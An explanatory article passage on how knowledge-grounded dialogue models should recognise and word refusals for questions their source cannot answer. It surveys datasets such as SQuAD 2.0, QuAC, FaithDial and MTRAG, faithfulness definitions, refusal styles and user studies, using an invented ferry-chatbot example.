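# How dialogue models should decline questions their knowledge source cannot answer

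## Dialogue models that answer from a source

A dialogue model is a computer program that takes part in a conversation by producing text. Many organisations want such a program to answer only from material they have chosen, such as a bank's help pages, a product manual or a Wikipedia article. This material is the model's knowledge source. The arrangement is attractive because anyone can check a reply against the text it should rest on. It also has a built-in difficulty: users don't know what the source contains, so sooner or later they ask for something it leaves out. A question whose answer the source does not contain is an unanswerable question, even if the answer is easy to find elsewhere. A reply that tells the user so is a refusal, or in some papers a fallback response. (Much of the AI literature uses "refusal" for turning down harmful requests, which is a different subject.)

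### How a model produces a reply

Nearly all current dialogue models are language models, which are neural networks that take a text and compute how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. To get a reply, software first joins everything the model needs into one text. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, includes a typical layout: the title of a Wikipedia article, a background paragraph, the passage to answer from, the earlier questions with their answers, the new question, and finally the word "Answer:". The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and appends it to the text. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

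In symbols, let K be the knowledge source, H the conversation so far and y₁, …, y_T the tokens of the reply. The probability of the whole reply is a product of one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid H, K) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, H, K)$$

This formula includes no check of the reply against K. The probabilities depend on both the source and what the network learned in training, and a refusal is one possible sequence of tokens among the candidate answers. The first token can matter a lot. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) told two models to reply "unanswerable" whenever a passage lacked the answer. They could then use the probability of a single token, "un", to estimate how likely a model was to decline.

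The probabilities come from training, usually in two stages. Pretraining runs the network over an enormous amount of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the wanted task, in this case conversations that come with a source and a reference reply, often one that a person wrote. For each example the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, so as to reduce the loss

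$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, H, K)$$

which amounts to raising the probability of the reference reply. This is maximum-likelihood training. The fine-tuned model comes to imitate the people who wrote the replies, including whatever they did when the source ran out.

Developers can also tell a model in its prompt to decline such questions, without retraining it. In *MTRAG-UN*, a test of conversational question answering, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) instruct each model to answer in under 150 words, based on the documents supplied. If the documents hold no answer, the model is to reply "I do not have specific information".

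### One fixed passage or many retrieved ones

The simplest knowledge source is a single text that stays the same throughout the conversation. Organisations that deploy such models often have thousands of documents, so they add a search program that picks a few passages for each question, and the model answers from those. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of MTRAG-UN, split its documents into passages of 512 tokens and gave the model the question, the earlier turns, instructions and five passages. Each conversation draws on 16.9 different relevant passages on average, so the knowledge source changes during the conversation.

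With retrieval, the collection may contain the answer but the search may miss it, leaving the model unable to answer from the passages it receives. This is more likely in conversation, because people abbreviate. A user who has just asked about Apple's chief executive may next ask "its address?", which is useless as a search query until another model rewrites it as a full question. Even with such rewriting, the best search method that Katsis and colleagues tried found 89% of the relevant passages for opening questions and only 47% for later ones. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) sorted 800 unanswerable questions in six languages by cause, and one category is factual questions that lack an answer only because retrieval failed to fetch an article containing it.

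To test the model separately from the search, researchers give it the right passages directly. An unanswerable question has no right passages, so Katsis and colleagues give the model none in this setting, which is a strong hint that the question is unanswerable. In ordinary use, the search still returns five passages, and some may look relevant.

### Hallucination, faithfulness and an invented example

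Suppose a ferry company's chatbot has a single notice as its knowledge source. The notice lists departures at 9:15 and 14:40 and free travel for bicycles. A passenger asks whether she can bring her dog, but the notice has nothing about dogs.

The model might reply, "Yes, dogs travel free as long as they stay on a lead." This is fluent and plausible, but it is a hallucination, meaning content that the knowledge source does not support. Or the model might reply, "I can't help with that." This contains nothing made up, but the passenger cannot tell whether the chatbot misunderstood her, the ferry bans dogs, or the information is missing. A better reply would be, "The notice I have covers sailing times and bicycles but doesn't mention dogs, so please check with the ferry company before you travel." This is an appropriate refusal because it is honest about the gap, adds nothing unsupported and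 gives her a next step. If she had asked about bicycles, any refusal would have been a false refusal, because the notice answers that question.

*FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) defines a reply as faithful if some non-empty part of the source entails it, meaning that the reply must be true if that part is true. A faithful reply can still be false if the source is wrong. If the 9:15 sailing moved to 9:30 last week, a model that repeats 9:15 from the old notice is still faithful. The reply about dogs on leads is a hallucination even if dogs do travel free, because nothing in the notice supports it. Read strictly, a bare "I don't know" also fails the test, since no line of the notice entails it. Dziri and colleagues separately require the model, in such cases, to admit ignorance and then move the conversation forward with what the source does contain.

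### The Wizard of Wikipedia task

Much of the research on fine-tuning for refusals builds on *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), a collection of conversations between pairs of crowdworkers about topics such as Gouda cheese, commuting or Arnold Schwarzenegger. One worker, whom later papers call the seeker, was curious about the topic and asked questions or chatted freely. The other, the wizard, could read Wikipedia text that the seeker could not see. Before each of the wizard's turns, a search program fetched the openings of articles that matched the latest exchange. The wizard selected the sentence most useful for a reply, or "no sentence used", and then wrote the reply. The collection contains 22,311 dialogues of about nine turns each.

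Dinan and colleagues then trained models to take the wizard's place. Their generative model picks a sentence from the search results, joins it to the conversation and generates a reply word by word. The best models picked the same sentence as the human wizard only about a quarter of the time, although another sentence might often have served as well. On topics absent from the fine-tuning data, pretraining on Reddit conversations raised the share of matching choices from 12.2% to 23.7%.

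The wizards were told to inform their partner and to present the knowledge in a fun and engaging way. They could press a button to indicate that they had found nothing useful, but they didn't have to tell their partner. Many of their replies drew on their own lives or imagination, and a model trained on those replies imitates them. Dziri and colleagues released FaithDial, an edited version of these conversations in which crowdworkers rewrote the wizard's unsupported replies. When the chosen sentence lacks the answer, the wizard in the edited version admits ignorance and continues the conversation with information the sentence does contain.

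### When "no answer" was enough

Reading-comprehension tests, in which a program has to answer a question about a given paragraph, already included unanswerable questions. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) published SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 unanswerable questions to an existing set about Wikipedia paragraphs. They asked crowdworkers to write questions that looked answerable and had a tempting wrong answer in the text. For example, one question is about the name of a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, but does name the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A program that only looks for a name of the right kind will pick that act. For both programs and people, roughly half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions were the planted ones.

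To decline a question, the models of the time only had to compute a probability that it had no answer and abstain if that probability was above a set threshold. Otherwise, they answered with a stretch of text selected from the paragraph. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (Aperstein, Gottlib and colleagues, 2025) describes a common later design in which the model chooses directly between the possible stretches of text and an extra "no answer" option. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scored 1 and anything else scored 0. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9 out of 100 on the whole test, compared with 66.3 for the best model in 2018 and 89.5 for people.

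Two other datasets from the same year put the questions into conversations. In *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), a student sees the heading of a Wikipedia section and the article's first paragraph, and asks questions to learn about the section. A teacher who has the full section replies with an excerpt or "No answer". Teachers gave "No answer" to 20.2% of roughly 98,000 questions. *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) uses "unknown" for the same purpose, but for only 1.3% of its questions.

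The difference is most likely because CoQA's questioners could see the passage and QuAC's students could not. Yatskar (2018) supports this with a comparison by hand, *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, which found that 71% of the sampled QuAC questions marked unanswerable asked for something the section could well have contained but didn't. SQuAD 2.0 had many more confused questions, such as ones built on a false premise, and many of CoQA's few unanswerable questions were labelling errors. QuAC's students are therefore the closest of the three groups to someone typing into the ferry company's chatbot.

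### What a conversation adds

One QuAC dialogue, about the invasion of Gaelic Ireland, shows why a bare "No answer" label can be insufficient. The student asks whether invasions were common and gets "No answer". The student asks for anything else of interest and gets a fact about a papal bull. The student then asks who led the invasion and whether England defeated the Irish armies, and gets "No answer" both times. The dialogue ends there because the rules allowed no more than two unanswerable questions. These were good questions, as Choi and colleagues remark, but the student leaves without learning what the section covers or what would have been worth asking. QuAC's teachers could signal whether to pursue a line of questioning, but they could not explain in their own words what the section lacked.

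When a dialogue model declines a request, the conversation continues from the wording of its refusal. In *Saying No is An Art*, Shrivastava, Dhole and colleagues (2020) give the example of a flight-booking system whose user asks to talk to Prime Minister Modi. One possible response ignores the request and asks for a departure city. Another adds "I'm not sure about that" before the same question. The response they prefer restates the request, admits that the system doesn't know how to arrange it, and then offers to book a flight. They argue that stock phrases leave users thinking the system never understood them.

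To produce fitting refusals at scale, Shrivastava and colleagues wrote grammatical rules that turn a question into a "don't know" reply, then fine-tuned a model on the output of those rules. Human raters judged 87.2% of the model's replies grammatical, compared with 81.6% for the rules alone, but found them somewhat less relevant (3.66 compared with 3.97 on a five-point scale). The examples suggest that the model's freer wording makes it easier for a reply to drift from the question. For "How can I join MIT?", the rules produced a plain admission of not knowing how to join MIT, while the model's reply expressed uncertainty about the eligibility criteria, which the question hadn't mentioned.

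Mistakes can also affect later turns, because each reply the model gives becomes part of H. If the model invents a rule about dogs on leads, that rule can shape its answer when the passenger then asks where on the ferry the dogs should sit.

### Recognition and wording

A good refusal depends on telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones and then wording a reply that serves the user. SQuAD 2.0 measures only the first ability. Shrivastava and colleagues' generator handles only the second, wording replies to questions already taken to be unanswerable. Some systems deliberately separate the two steps. In *PassiveQA* (2026), fixed conditions first establish why a query has no answer, for instance because it is too vague or the needed facts are entirely missing. A language model then receives that reason and an instruction to write a brief, honest refusal.

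Most dialogue models judge whether the source contains an answer and write the reply in one stream of tokens, which makes failures hard to diagnose. Evidence suggests that a model can invent an answer even when the network has internally distinguished the question as unanswerable. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested three models on questions paired with passages. On a set of real Google queries, the 11-billion-parameter model Flan-T5 scored 5.7 out of 100 at detecting the unanswerable ones. It scored 85.6 when given an instruction on what to do if there was no answer. Even without that instruction, a simple classifier could separate answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

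A classifier of this kind shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Lavi and colleagues found a direction in the activations that tracks unanswerability, and when they pushed the activations far enough along it, the model abstained in 96% of cases. The signal can therefore drive the reply, but without intervention it often doesn't. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) covers 30 pairings of models and datasets and reports that the models still lean towards answering on 27% of unanswerable questions, although their internal scores separate answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) documents a similar gap for questions that omit necessary details, where models may detect the omission but still give a definite answer. Probing activations and counting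 refusals can thus give quite different figures for how well the same model recognizes unanswerable questions.

A model that recognizes when its source cannot answer a question must still word its refusal accurately. If the ferry chatbot replied "There is no dog policy on this route", it would avoid inventing an answer but assert something the notice does not support. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of how models decline, classifies such unsupported denials separately and does not count them as correct abstentions. Refusing to answer the passenger who asked about her bicycle would also be wrong, even if the refusal were courteous and specific.

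## What makes a question unanswerable from a source

To call a refusal false, one has to know whether the source answers the question, and the question alone does not settle that. Lu, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *On Controlling Fallback Responses for Grounded Dialogue Generation*, treat answerability as something a conversation has only relative to the knowledge a search has retrieved for it. Writing q for the user's latest question, with H and K as before, the definition is

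$$A(q, H, K) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K \text{ contains an answer to } q \text{, read in the light of } H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Whether a question is answerable depends on the conversation so far, the question itself and the source, and changing any one of them can change the label. Suppose the ferry passenger has been talking about her dog and asks, "Does it travel free?" The notice covers only sailing times and bicycles, so the question is unanswerable. It would be answerable if she had been talking about her bicycle, if she had asked "When is the first sailing?" instead, or if the company added a line about dogs to the notice.

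The role of H makes tests harder to build. For some items in MTRAG-UN, Rosenthal and colleagues added vague, human-written questions to the end of existing conversations. Three quarters of these questions followed conversations on the same or a similar topic, and the rest simulated a sudden change of subject. Reviewers then had to remove cases where the conversation accidentally made the question clear.

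### Five kinds of gap

In MTRAG, Katsis and colleagues call a question answerable if the passages answer it fully, partially answerable if they answer only part of it, and unanswerable if they answer none of it. A fourth label, "conversational", covers turns such as "Thank you" that contain no question. MTRAG-UN defines an unanswerable question as one for which the annotator looked for relevant passages and found none. The two definitions will usually agree, but the newer one depends on a search that may have missed a relevant passage. MTRAG-UN also adds the label "underspecified", for a question too vague or ambiguous to have a single clear intent.

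Questions that rest on a false assumption are often labeled "unanswerable" too, as are questions whose answer is in the collection but not in the retrieved passages. Users could ask the ferry chatbot all five kinds of question.

| Kind | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | "Can I bring my dog?" | Any mention of dogs |
| Partially answerable | "When does the first ferry leave and arrive?" | The arrival time |
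| Underspecified | "When does mine leave?" | Which sailing she has booked |
| False presupposition | "When does the midnight ferry leave?" | A midnight ferry |
| Retrieval failure | "What does a child's ticket cost?" | The fares page, which exists but which the search did not fetch |

When a question is underspecified, the user has the missing information. The source may contain an answer for every possible reading, so "I don't know" would be misleading and would withhold information the user could get if asked to clarify. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore want the model to ask a clarifying question, whose form depends on the number of readings. If there are two or three, the model briefly describes each and asks which one the user means. If there are roughly four to eight, it only names them, and if there are more, it asks an open question.

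*AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests of when models should decline, makes the same distinction between information missing from the context and information missing from the question. The taxonomy in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) includes vague questions that leave out a necessary component, contain an ambiguous word or reference, or change meaning with the perspective or level of detail. The title question is arguably of the last type, since a club's wealth could mean its revenue or its owner's fortune.

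When a question lacks a necessary detail, asking for it is better than guessing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested research agents (programs that search for material and write up an answer) on queries with details removed. The agents most often answered without noticing the omission. When they did notice, they usually answered after stating an assumption, which did not reliably improve the answer.

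Questions with false presuppositions are harder to classify. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a question that Google answered with "Thomas Edison" in January 2021. Any name would have been wrong, because giving one accepts that a linguist invented the lightbulb. Two of the researchers examined 100 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries paired with Wikipedia pages. They agreed that 30 contained an assumption the page could not verify. One of these asked for the stock symbol for Mars candy, but the company is not publicly traded. Another 6 were paired with the wrong page, such as a question about the Salvation Army's arrival in Australia that was paired with an article on the Safe Schools Coalition Australia, and 8 were answerable after all. The two researchers' agreement on which questions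 had a failed presupposition was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.586, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so these shares are approximate.

An assumption the source cannot verify is different from one it contradicts. If the page on Mars doesn't mention a stock symbol, a faithful model can only report that it found no evidence of one. But one SQuAD 2.0 question asks after which battle Union forces left Jacksonville for good, when according to the paragraph they returned and held the city for the rest of the war. A model can use the paragraph to correct this assumption, which is more useful than refusing to answer. SQuAD 2.0 labels both kinds of question "no answer".

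When retrieval fails, whether a question is unanswerable depends on what counts as the knowledge source. If a company's website lists a child's fare but the search misses that page, the question is unanswerable from the passages the model received, though the company would count the whole website as the source and the search as at fault. A refusal that begins "The pages I found don't mention..." is true under either definition, whereas "We have no information on..." is false when the fares page exists.

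### Is "Do you surf?" unanswerable?

Missing facts account for only some refusals in conversation. Dziri and colleagues had a linguist annotate 45 FaithDial dialogues containing 400 responses. Unanswerable utterances appeared in 48% of the dialogues, and in those dialogues an average of a third of the wizard's replies were refusals. Objective questions about the topic prompted 50% of the refusals, personal questions 30% and requests for opinions 20%. These figures rest on one person's judgement of a small sample. They imply roughly 30 to 65 refusals, depending on whether the 400 responses include the seeker's turns.

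One personal question in FaithDial is "Do you surf?", asked by a seeker who wants to learn but is afraid of sharks. The wizard's source is a sentence defining surfing. In the original conversation, the wizard claims to love surfing. In the edited version, it replies that surfing is impossible for a virtual bot, sympathises about the sharks, and then explains what a surfer does.

Under the formula, the question is unanswerable because a definition of surfing contains nothing about the speaker. But the edited reply correctly answers "no" instead of admitting ignorance. It relies on the wizard's role, which Dziri and colleagues define as that of a bot. Under their strict definition of faithfulness, the "no" is unsupported, since the sentence about surfing could be true even if the speaker were human. The neatest fix is to include a description of the model in K. "Do you surf?" then becomes answerable,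 while "How many people surf in Portugal?" stays unanswerable until someone supplies a source on it.

A model could plausibly learn to respond to "Do you...?" with a remark about being a bot without using the source, so success on personal questions is weak evidence that it can detect when the source lacks a fact.

Questions that ask for opinions also vary in whether a source can answer them. *AbstentionBench* lists subjective questions among those a model should decline. Katsis and colleagues treat "opinion" as a type of question, separate from its answerability, and one of their four collections consists of forum posts about personal finance, which are full of opinions. If a post recommends paying off a credit card first, a model can faithfully report that view, even though it has no view of its own.

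### Three ways to make unanswerable test items

Early datasets contained unanswerable questions mostly by accident. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) recounts that these were easy to detect because the text offered no plausible answer. Researchers have since created unanswerable questions deliberately, but each method leaves a clue that a model can use instead of reading the text.

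Crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. These questions had to fit their paragraph's topic, so a program that merely counts shared words cannot easily pick them out. Rajpurkar and colleagues found them harder for models than unanswerable questions made automatically, either by editing words according to rules or by pairing questions with other paragraphs. The best system scored at least 15 points lower on the crowdworkers' questions.

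People wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions with the paragraph in front of them, often by altering its wording. In a sample of 100 of these questions, 21% swapped a name, number or date, 20% used an antonym, 9% added or removed a negation, and 7% turned out to be answerable. A model can therefore do well by looking for a local mismatch between question and text. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* reports that a strong system given the paragraph correctly judged whether SQuAD 2.0 questions were answerable 94.1% of the time. A classifier that saw only the question managed 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Real users haven't read the paragraph and don't form questions by altering its sentences, so the 94.1% may be a poor guide to how well a system would judge their questions.

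The second method starts with questions people ask without seeing the answer, then has annotators look for one. These questions are more natural, but their wording can still reveal whether they are answerable. On Natural Questions, the question-only classifier reached 72.7%, compared with 58.9% for always choosing the more common label. For example, a request for the "top 10 air defense systems in the world" is likely to be unanswerable there, because the annotators had to find a single paragraph that answered it.

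In MTRAG, missing passages are an even cruder clue that a question is unanswerable. Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026), in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, describe the winning entry in a competition built on this benchmark. All 97 unanswerable questions in their part of the competition came with an empty source. Their system replied "I don't have an answer" whenever the source was empty, without calling a model, and got a perfect score on these questions. They recommend adding irrelevant passages to future versions. They also point out that annotators can overlook evidence, especially for a broad question such as how to open a small business, whose relevant material is scattered. Some "unanswerable" labels may therefore be wrong.

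The third method is to swap sources between conversations. Lu and colleagues took pairs of film conversations, each with its own text about the film, and exchanged the texts. They labelled the original pairings answerable and the swapped ones unanswerable. This method takes little effort and produced a dataset of about 126,000 items, on which they trained models to refuse. However, a model can take a shortcut by checking whether the conversation and source concern the same film, without judging whether the source contains a particular fact. Lu and colleagues recognised this risk and kept to a single domain to make the mismatch less obvious. Their best classifiers reached only about 82% accuracy, so the task isn't trivial, but it is still a test of relevance.

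The "answerable" half of that dataset is doubtful too. Lu and colleagues assumed that the original speakers based what they said on their texts. Dziri and colleagues cite an audit of the same film conversations in which 61.4% of responses had no support in the source. An unsupported reply doesn't prove that the source lacked an answer, but it undermines the assumption that the speakers relied on their texts.

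Katsis and colleagues had little success getting a language model to write unanswerable questions, because the model often produced questions that could be at least partly answered from the documents.

### Building a label from sentences

In a search setting, the answer may be spread over several passages, so judging whether a question is answerable requires deciding how to combine evidence from individual sentences. Lajewska and Balog (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Factual Response Generation*, built the CAsT-answerability dataset for this purpose. It extends a conversational search benchmark in which annotators had read the five most relevant passages for each question and marked the snippets that help answer it. Lajewska and Balog added five random irrelevant passages per question.

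Lajewska and Balog label a sentence 1 if it overlaps a marked snippet and 0 if it doesn't. A passage counts as answerable if it contains at least one sentence labelled 1, and a ranked list of three passages counts as answerable if it contains at least one answerable passage. They took nearly every possible set of three passages for 38 test questions and obtained 4,035 answerable lists and 504 unanswerable ones. Because one relevant sentence is enough, a question that would be partially answerable under MTRAG's labels counts as answerable here, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

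Their detector follows the same route. A small language model, fine-tuned for the task, estimates the probability s that a given sentence contains part of the answer. In the best version, a passage takes the score of its highest-scoring sentence, and the list takes the average over its passages:

$$p_i = \max_j s_{ij}, \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{3}(p_1 + p_2 + p_3)$$

The list counts as answerable if r exceeds 0.25. To see why averaging helps, suppose one passage scores 0.9 and the other two score 0.05. The average is 0.33, so one good passage is enough. If the top score is a doubtful 0.6, the average falls to 0.23 and the list counts as unanswerable. Taking the maximum again, with its threshold of 0.5, would have made the list count as answerable.

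This version classified 89.1% of the lists correctly, compared with 79.0% for the version that took the maximum at both steps. Extra training on SQuAD 2.0 improved the judgements on single sentences but lowered the best result for lists to 84.8%, perhaps because SQuAD's answers are short and training on them makes the classifier more likely to miss longer ones. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, was better at judging single passages (78.7%, against 67.6% for the best trained classifier), but combining its passage judgements gave only 83.9% on lists.

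Of the 4,539 lists, 4,035 are answerable, so a program that always replied "answerable" would be right 88.9% of the time. The best detector beats that by 0.2 percentage points, and GPT-3.5 falls below it. These results suggest that Lajewska and Balog's detector is not the strong baseline they call it. Accuracy on the 504 unanswerable lists alone would be far more informative, because those are the ones that call for a refusal.

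### Three hard cases

Some examples in the error analysis by Bondarenko and colleagues are hard to classify under the definitions. In one, a user has heard that a software toolchain is not available in South America, but according to the source, it is available in São Paulo. The source alone does not contradict the user, because it does not state that São Paulo is in South America. The reference reply corrects the user anyway, which seems right, since a definition that excluded all common knowledge would leave very few questions answerable. "K contains an answer" therefore means that K, combined with background any reader would bring, contains an answer, and people disagree about how much background to assume. Bondarenko and colleagues ask for written guidelines on outside knowledge that apply to both models and judges.

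Another user asks when "the season" of *Grey's Anatomy* premiered and concluded, and the passages describe five different seasons. The question has an answer for each season, so it is underspecified, and the reference reply asks which one the user means. The system listed the dates of several seasons but didn't ask. Its reply is close to acceptable, because Rosenthal and colleagues recommend a short answer for each option when there are only two or three.

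A third user asks whether "this outpatient clinic" offers mental health services to veterans in Minneapolis, and the passages describe several facilities. The same question with the same passages would be answerable if an earlier turn had identified one clinic, so an annotator could not label it without reading the conversation. The system picked a clinic and answered. Its reply could well pass a check for faithfulness to the passages, even if the user meant a different clinic.

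## What makes a refusal appropriate

A reply can be faithful to the source and still fail the user, so Dziri and colleagues gave FaithDial's wizard rules that go beyond faithfulness. First, the wizard may give only information that the source supports. Second, it must be conversational, rephrasing the source in natural language, asking follow-up questions and inviting the seeker's opinion. Third, as described earlier, it must admit ignorance when the source lacks the answer and continue with what the source does contain.

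One dialogue shows how crowdworkers applied these rules. A seeker who is afraid of sharks asks the wizard, "Do you surf?" In the original reply, the wizard claims to love surfing. Only the remark about riding the forward face of a wave comes from the source, so the reply is labeled "partial hallucination". In the edited reply, the wizard instead admits to being a bot, then turns the source's definition into a question by asking if the seeker knew that a surfer can ride either face of a wave.

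After this edit, the seeker's next turn, about sharks in the Gulf of Mexico, no longer made sense, so a worker replaced it with a question about whether there are waves outside the ocean. The next source sentence covers that, and the wizard answers that lakes and rivers can have standing waves, whereas the original wizard had invented a hidden cove near its home. The example is poor evidence that a good refusal steers real users towards answerable questions, because the worker was repairing a finished dialogue, presumably with the next source sentence in view. A definition of a surfer also does little to reassure someone who is afraid of sharks.

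### Why no passage entails "I don't know"

In symbols, Dziri and colleagues' definition of faithfulness calls a reply uₙ, given at turn n with knowledge Kₙ, faithful if and only if

$$\exists\, \Gamma_n \subseteq K_n,\ \Gamma_n \neq \varnothing, \quad \text{such that} \quad \Gamma_n \models u_n$$

Here Γₙ is a selection of at least one fact from the source, and the symbol ⊨ means "entails".

Neither "I don't know" nor "I am a bot" passes this test, because the source could be correct regardless of what the speaker is or knows. Taken literally, the definition therefore rules out almost every refusal.

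Rewording the refusal as a statement about the source, such as "The notice doesn't mention dogs", doesn't make it faithful. Adding sentences to a text never stops it from entailing what it did before. If the notice entailed that statement, it would still entail it after the company added a line about dogs, when the statement would be false. A text therefore cannot entail a statement about what it leaves out unless it makes that statement itself. An empty source, such as the one MTRAG supplies with its unanswerable questions, contains no fact to select, and no reply can be faithful to it.

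In practice, Dziri and colleagues are more lenient. They label as faithful a model's reply that begins "I am a bot so I can't be a paramedic" and then describes a paramedic's work. This is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

Naik, Murthi and colleagues (2026), in *VAKRA*, a test of programs that combine database queries with document searches, use a grading prompt that repairs the problem. It instructs a judge model to split a reply into its substantial claims, ignoring greetings and self-descriptions such as "I'm a helpful assistant". A claim is grounded if it rephrases the document or follows from it by trivial common sense. The prompt has a separate rule for claims of inability, meaning claims about the document or the model's own knowledge that amount to being unable to answer. Such a claim is grounded exactly when the document really does lack the required information.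 With A(q, H, K) as the answerability label defined earlier, and leaving out an intermediate grade for claims that need non-trivial common sense, the score of a claim c is

$$g(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \text{ follows from } K \\ 1 - A(q, H, K) & \text{if } c \text{ is a claim of inability} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A reply's score is the lowest score among its claims, so a single ungrounded claim makes the whole reply ungrounded. An honest refusal passes, while a false refusal counts as an ungrounded claim, just like an invented fact. "I am a bot" is excluded from scoring because it is a self-description.

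The repair has a practical weakness because the prompt, as printed, has slots for the document and the reply but none for the question. The judge can check the reply "The notice doesn't mention dogs" by searching the notice for dogs, but it has nothing to search for if the reply is "I can't answer that".

The rule also depends on which documents count as the source. Some of Naik and colleagues' questions come with a restriction, for example that the model must not use documents to answer questions about films. The model should then decline, even if a forbidden document contains the answer. An honest refusal would be "I'm not allowed to look that up" rather than "That information doesn't exist."

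### Styles of refusal

A grounded refusal can still be useless. The ferry chatbot could truthfully decline the question about the dog in at least five ways, each with its own risk.

| Style | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | "I do not have specific information." | The passenger can't tell if the chatbot understood her |
| Restated question | "I don't know whether you can bring your dog." | The rewording may change the question |
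| Reason | "The notice covers only sailing times and bicycles." | She still has to work out what to do next |
| Related fact | "The notice doesn't mention dogs, but bicycles travel free." | She may take the fact as an answer |
| Referral | "Please ask the ferry company about dogs." | The suggested source may be unhelpful or invented |

Rosenthal and colleagues require the fixed sentence in their prompt for MTRAG-UN. It suits a test because software can find it with a simple text search and it leaves the model no room to invent anything, but it is much less suitable for a passenger who wants to know what to do about her dog.

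Restating the question shows the user how the system interpreted it, but the model may add details the user didn't mention. Shrivastava and colleagues wrote grammatical rules that stay close to the user's words but work for only 54.6% of questions. Their fine-tuned model handles every question but adds an average of 2.57 new words per reply, compared with 0.91 for the rules. When asked about the effect of withdrawing 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, the model replied that it wasn't sure what its views on PM Modi's decision were, though the user had mentioned neither Modi nor anyone's views. Modi's government did withdraw the notes, but the model got this from its training, so even a refusal can contain unsupported material.

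*PassiveQA* combines a reason with a referral. The reason specifies whether the knowledge source lacks the topic altogether or only the needed detail, which helps the user decide whether to look elsewhere. If the model writes fewer than 20 characters, the software substitutes a template that gives the reason and suggests consulting "a specialised source". Because this referral is so vague, it avoids errors such as a wrong telephone number but gives the user little help.

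A system that declines a question can offer an alternative or provide it immediately. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a classification of how language models refuse requests, uses the term "executed alternative" only for replies that deliver other information or help. FaithDial's wizard does this when it explains what a surfer is. The flight-booking system that Shrivastava and colleagues describe only offers to book a flight. Providing the alternative immediately saves a turn, but the user may not want it.

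### What users think of refusals

Users dislike refusals without a reason. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (2024) presents two studies of four denial styles, one about things a model technically cannot do and the other about things a policy forbids. Participants rated brief, unexplained denials as more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the "diverting" style, which redirects the user.

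In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much giving a short reason for a refusal helps. They asked 599 adults in the United States to rate prewritten replies to 18 general-knowledge questions. One group saw nine correct answers and nine hallucinations. The other four groups saw either two or four refusals among the replies, with or without a reason. The reason was either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.

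Adding a reason to refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when there were two refusals. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not a statistically significant increase. Satisfaction with refusals was low even when they included a reason, and participants in all four groups were more satisfied with hallucinations, although they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers.

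Average satisfaction over all 18 replies was 3.38 for the system that never refused and 3.21 for the one that refused twice with reasons. Two replies scoring 1.91 would account for roughly that difference, so the refusals don't seem to have affected ratings of the other replies. Participants also rated the answers of refusing systems as no more accurate. Overall ratings of the systems did not differ significantly between the groups, except among people with a high need for cognitive closure (a strong preference for definite answers), who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. These people were also worse at telling correct answers from hallucinations.

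This study probably makes refusals look worse than they would in real use. The participants didn't need the answers, had no source to consult and couldn't ask a follow-up question. Someone about to board a ferry with a dog might be grateful to be told that the chatbot doesn't know. But the results show that satisfaction is a bad measure of whether a refusal is appropriate, because a developer who relied on these ratings would choose a model that makes things up.

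Other studies suggest that users want to know what they can do next. Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Resilient Chatbots*, showed 203 crowdworkers pairs of scenarios in which a chatbot misunderstood a request, such as one to add a daughter to a credit card. The chatbot then used one of eight strategies, which included repeating its opening prompt, listing options and passing the user to a human. Participants generally favoured options and explanations, partly because these gave them something to act on. Listing the topics a source covers could help in a similar way when a model lacks an answer, although that is a different problem from misunderstanding a question. *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (2023), which draws on recorded calls to automated dialogue systems, concludes that a system should not only report "no records that match your request"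 but also make suggestions, without appearing to limit the caller's options.

A refusal can give a true reason and still not help the user. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student who wanted a sample answer to an interview question and asked ChatGPT why it was qualified to be a community assistant. ChatGPT replied that a language model has no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and got a usable outline, but other students who got similar refusals did not rephrase their requests. "I'm just your virtual bot" has the same weakness unless the reply also addresses what the user wanted.

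### Should a model answer from memory?

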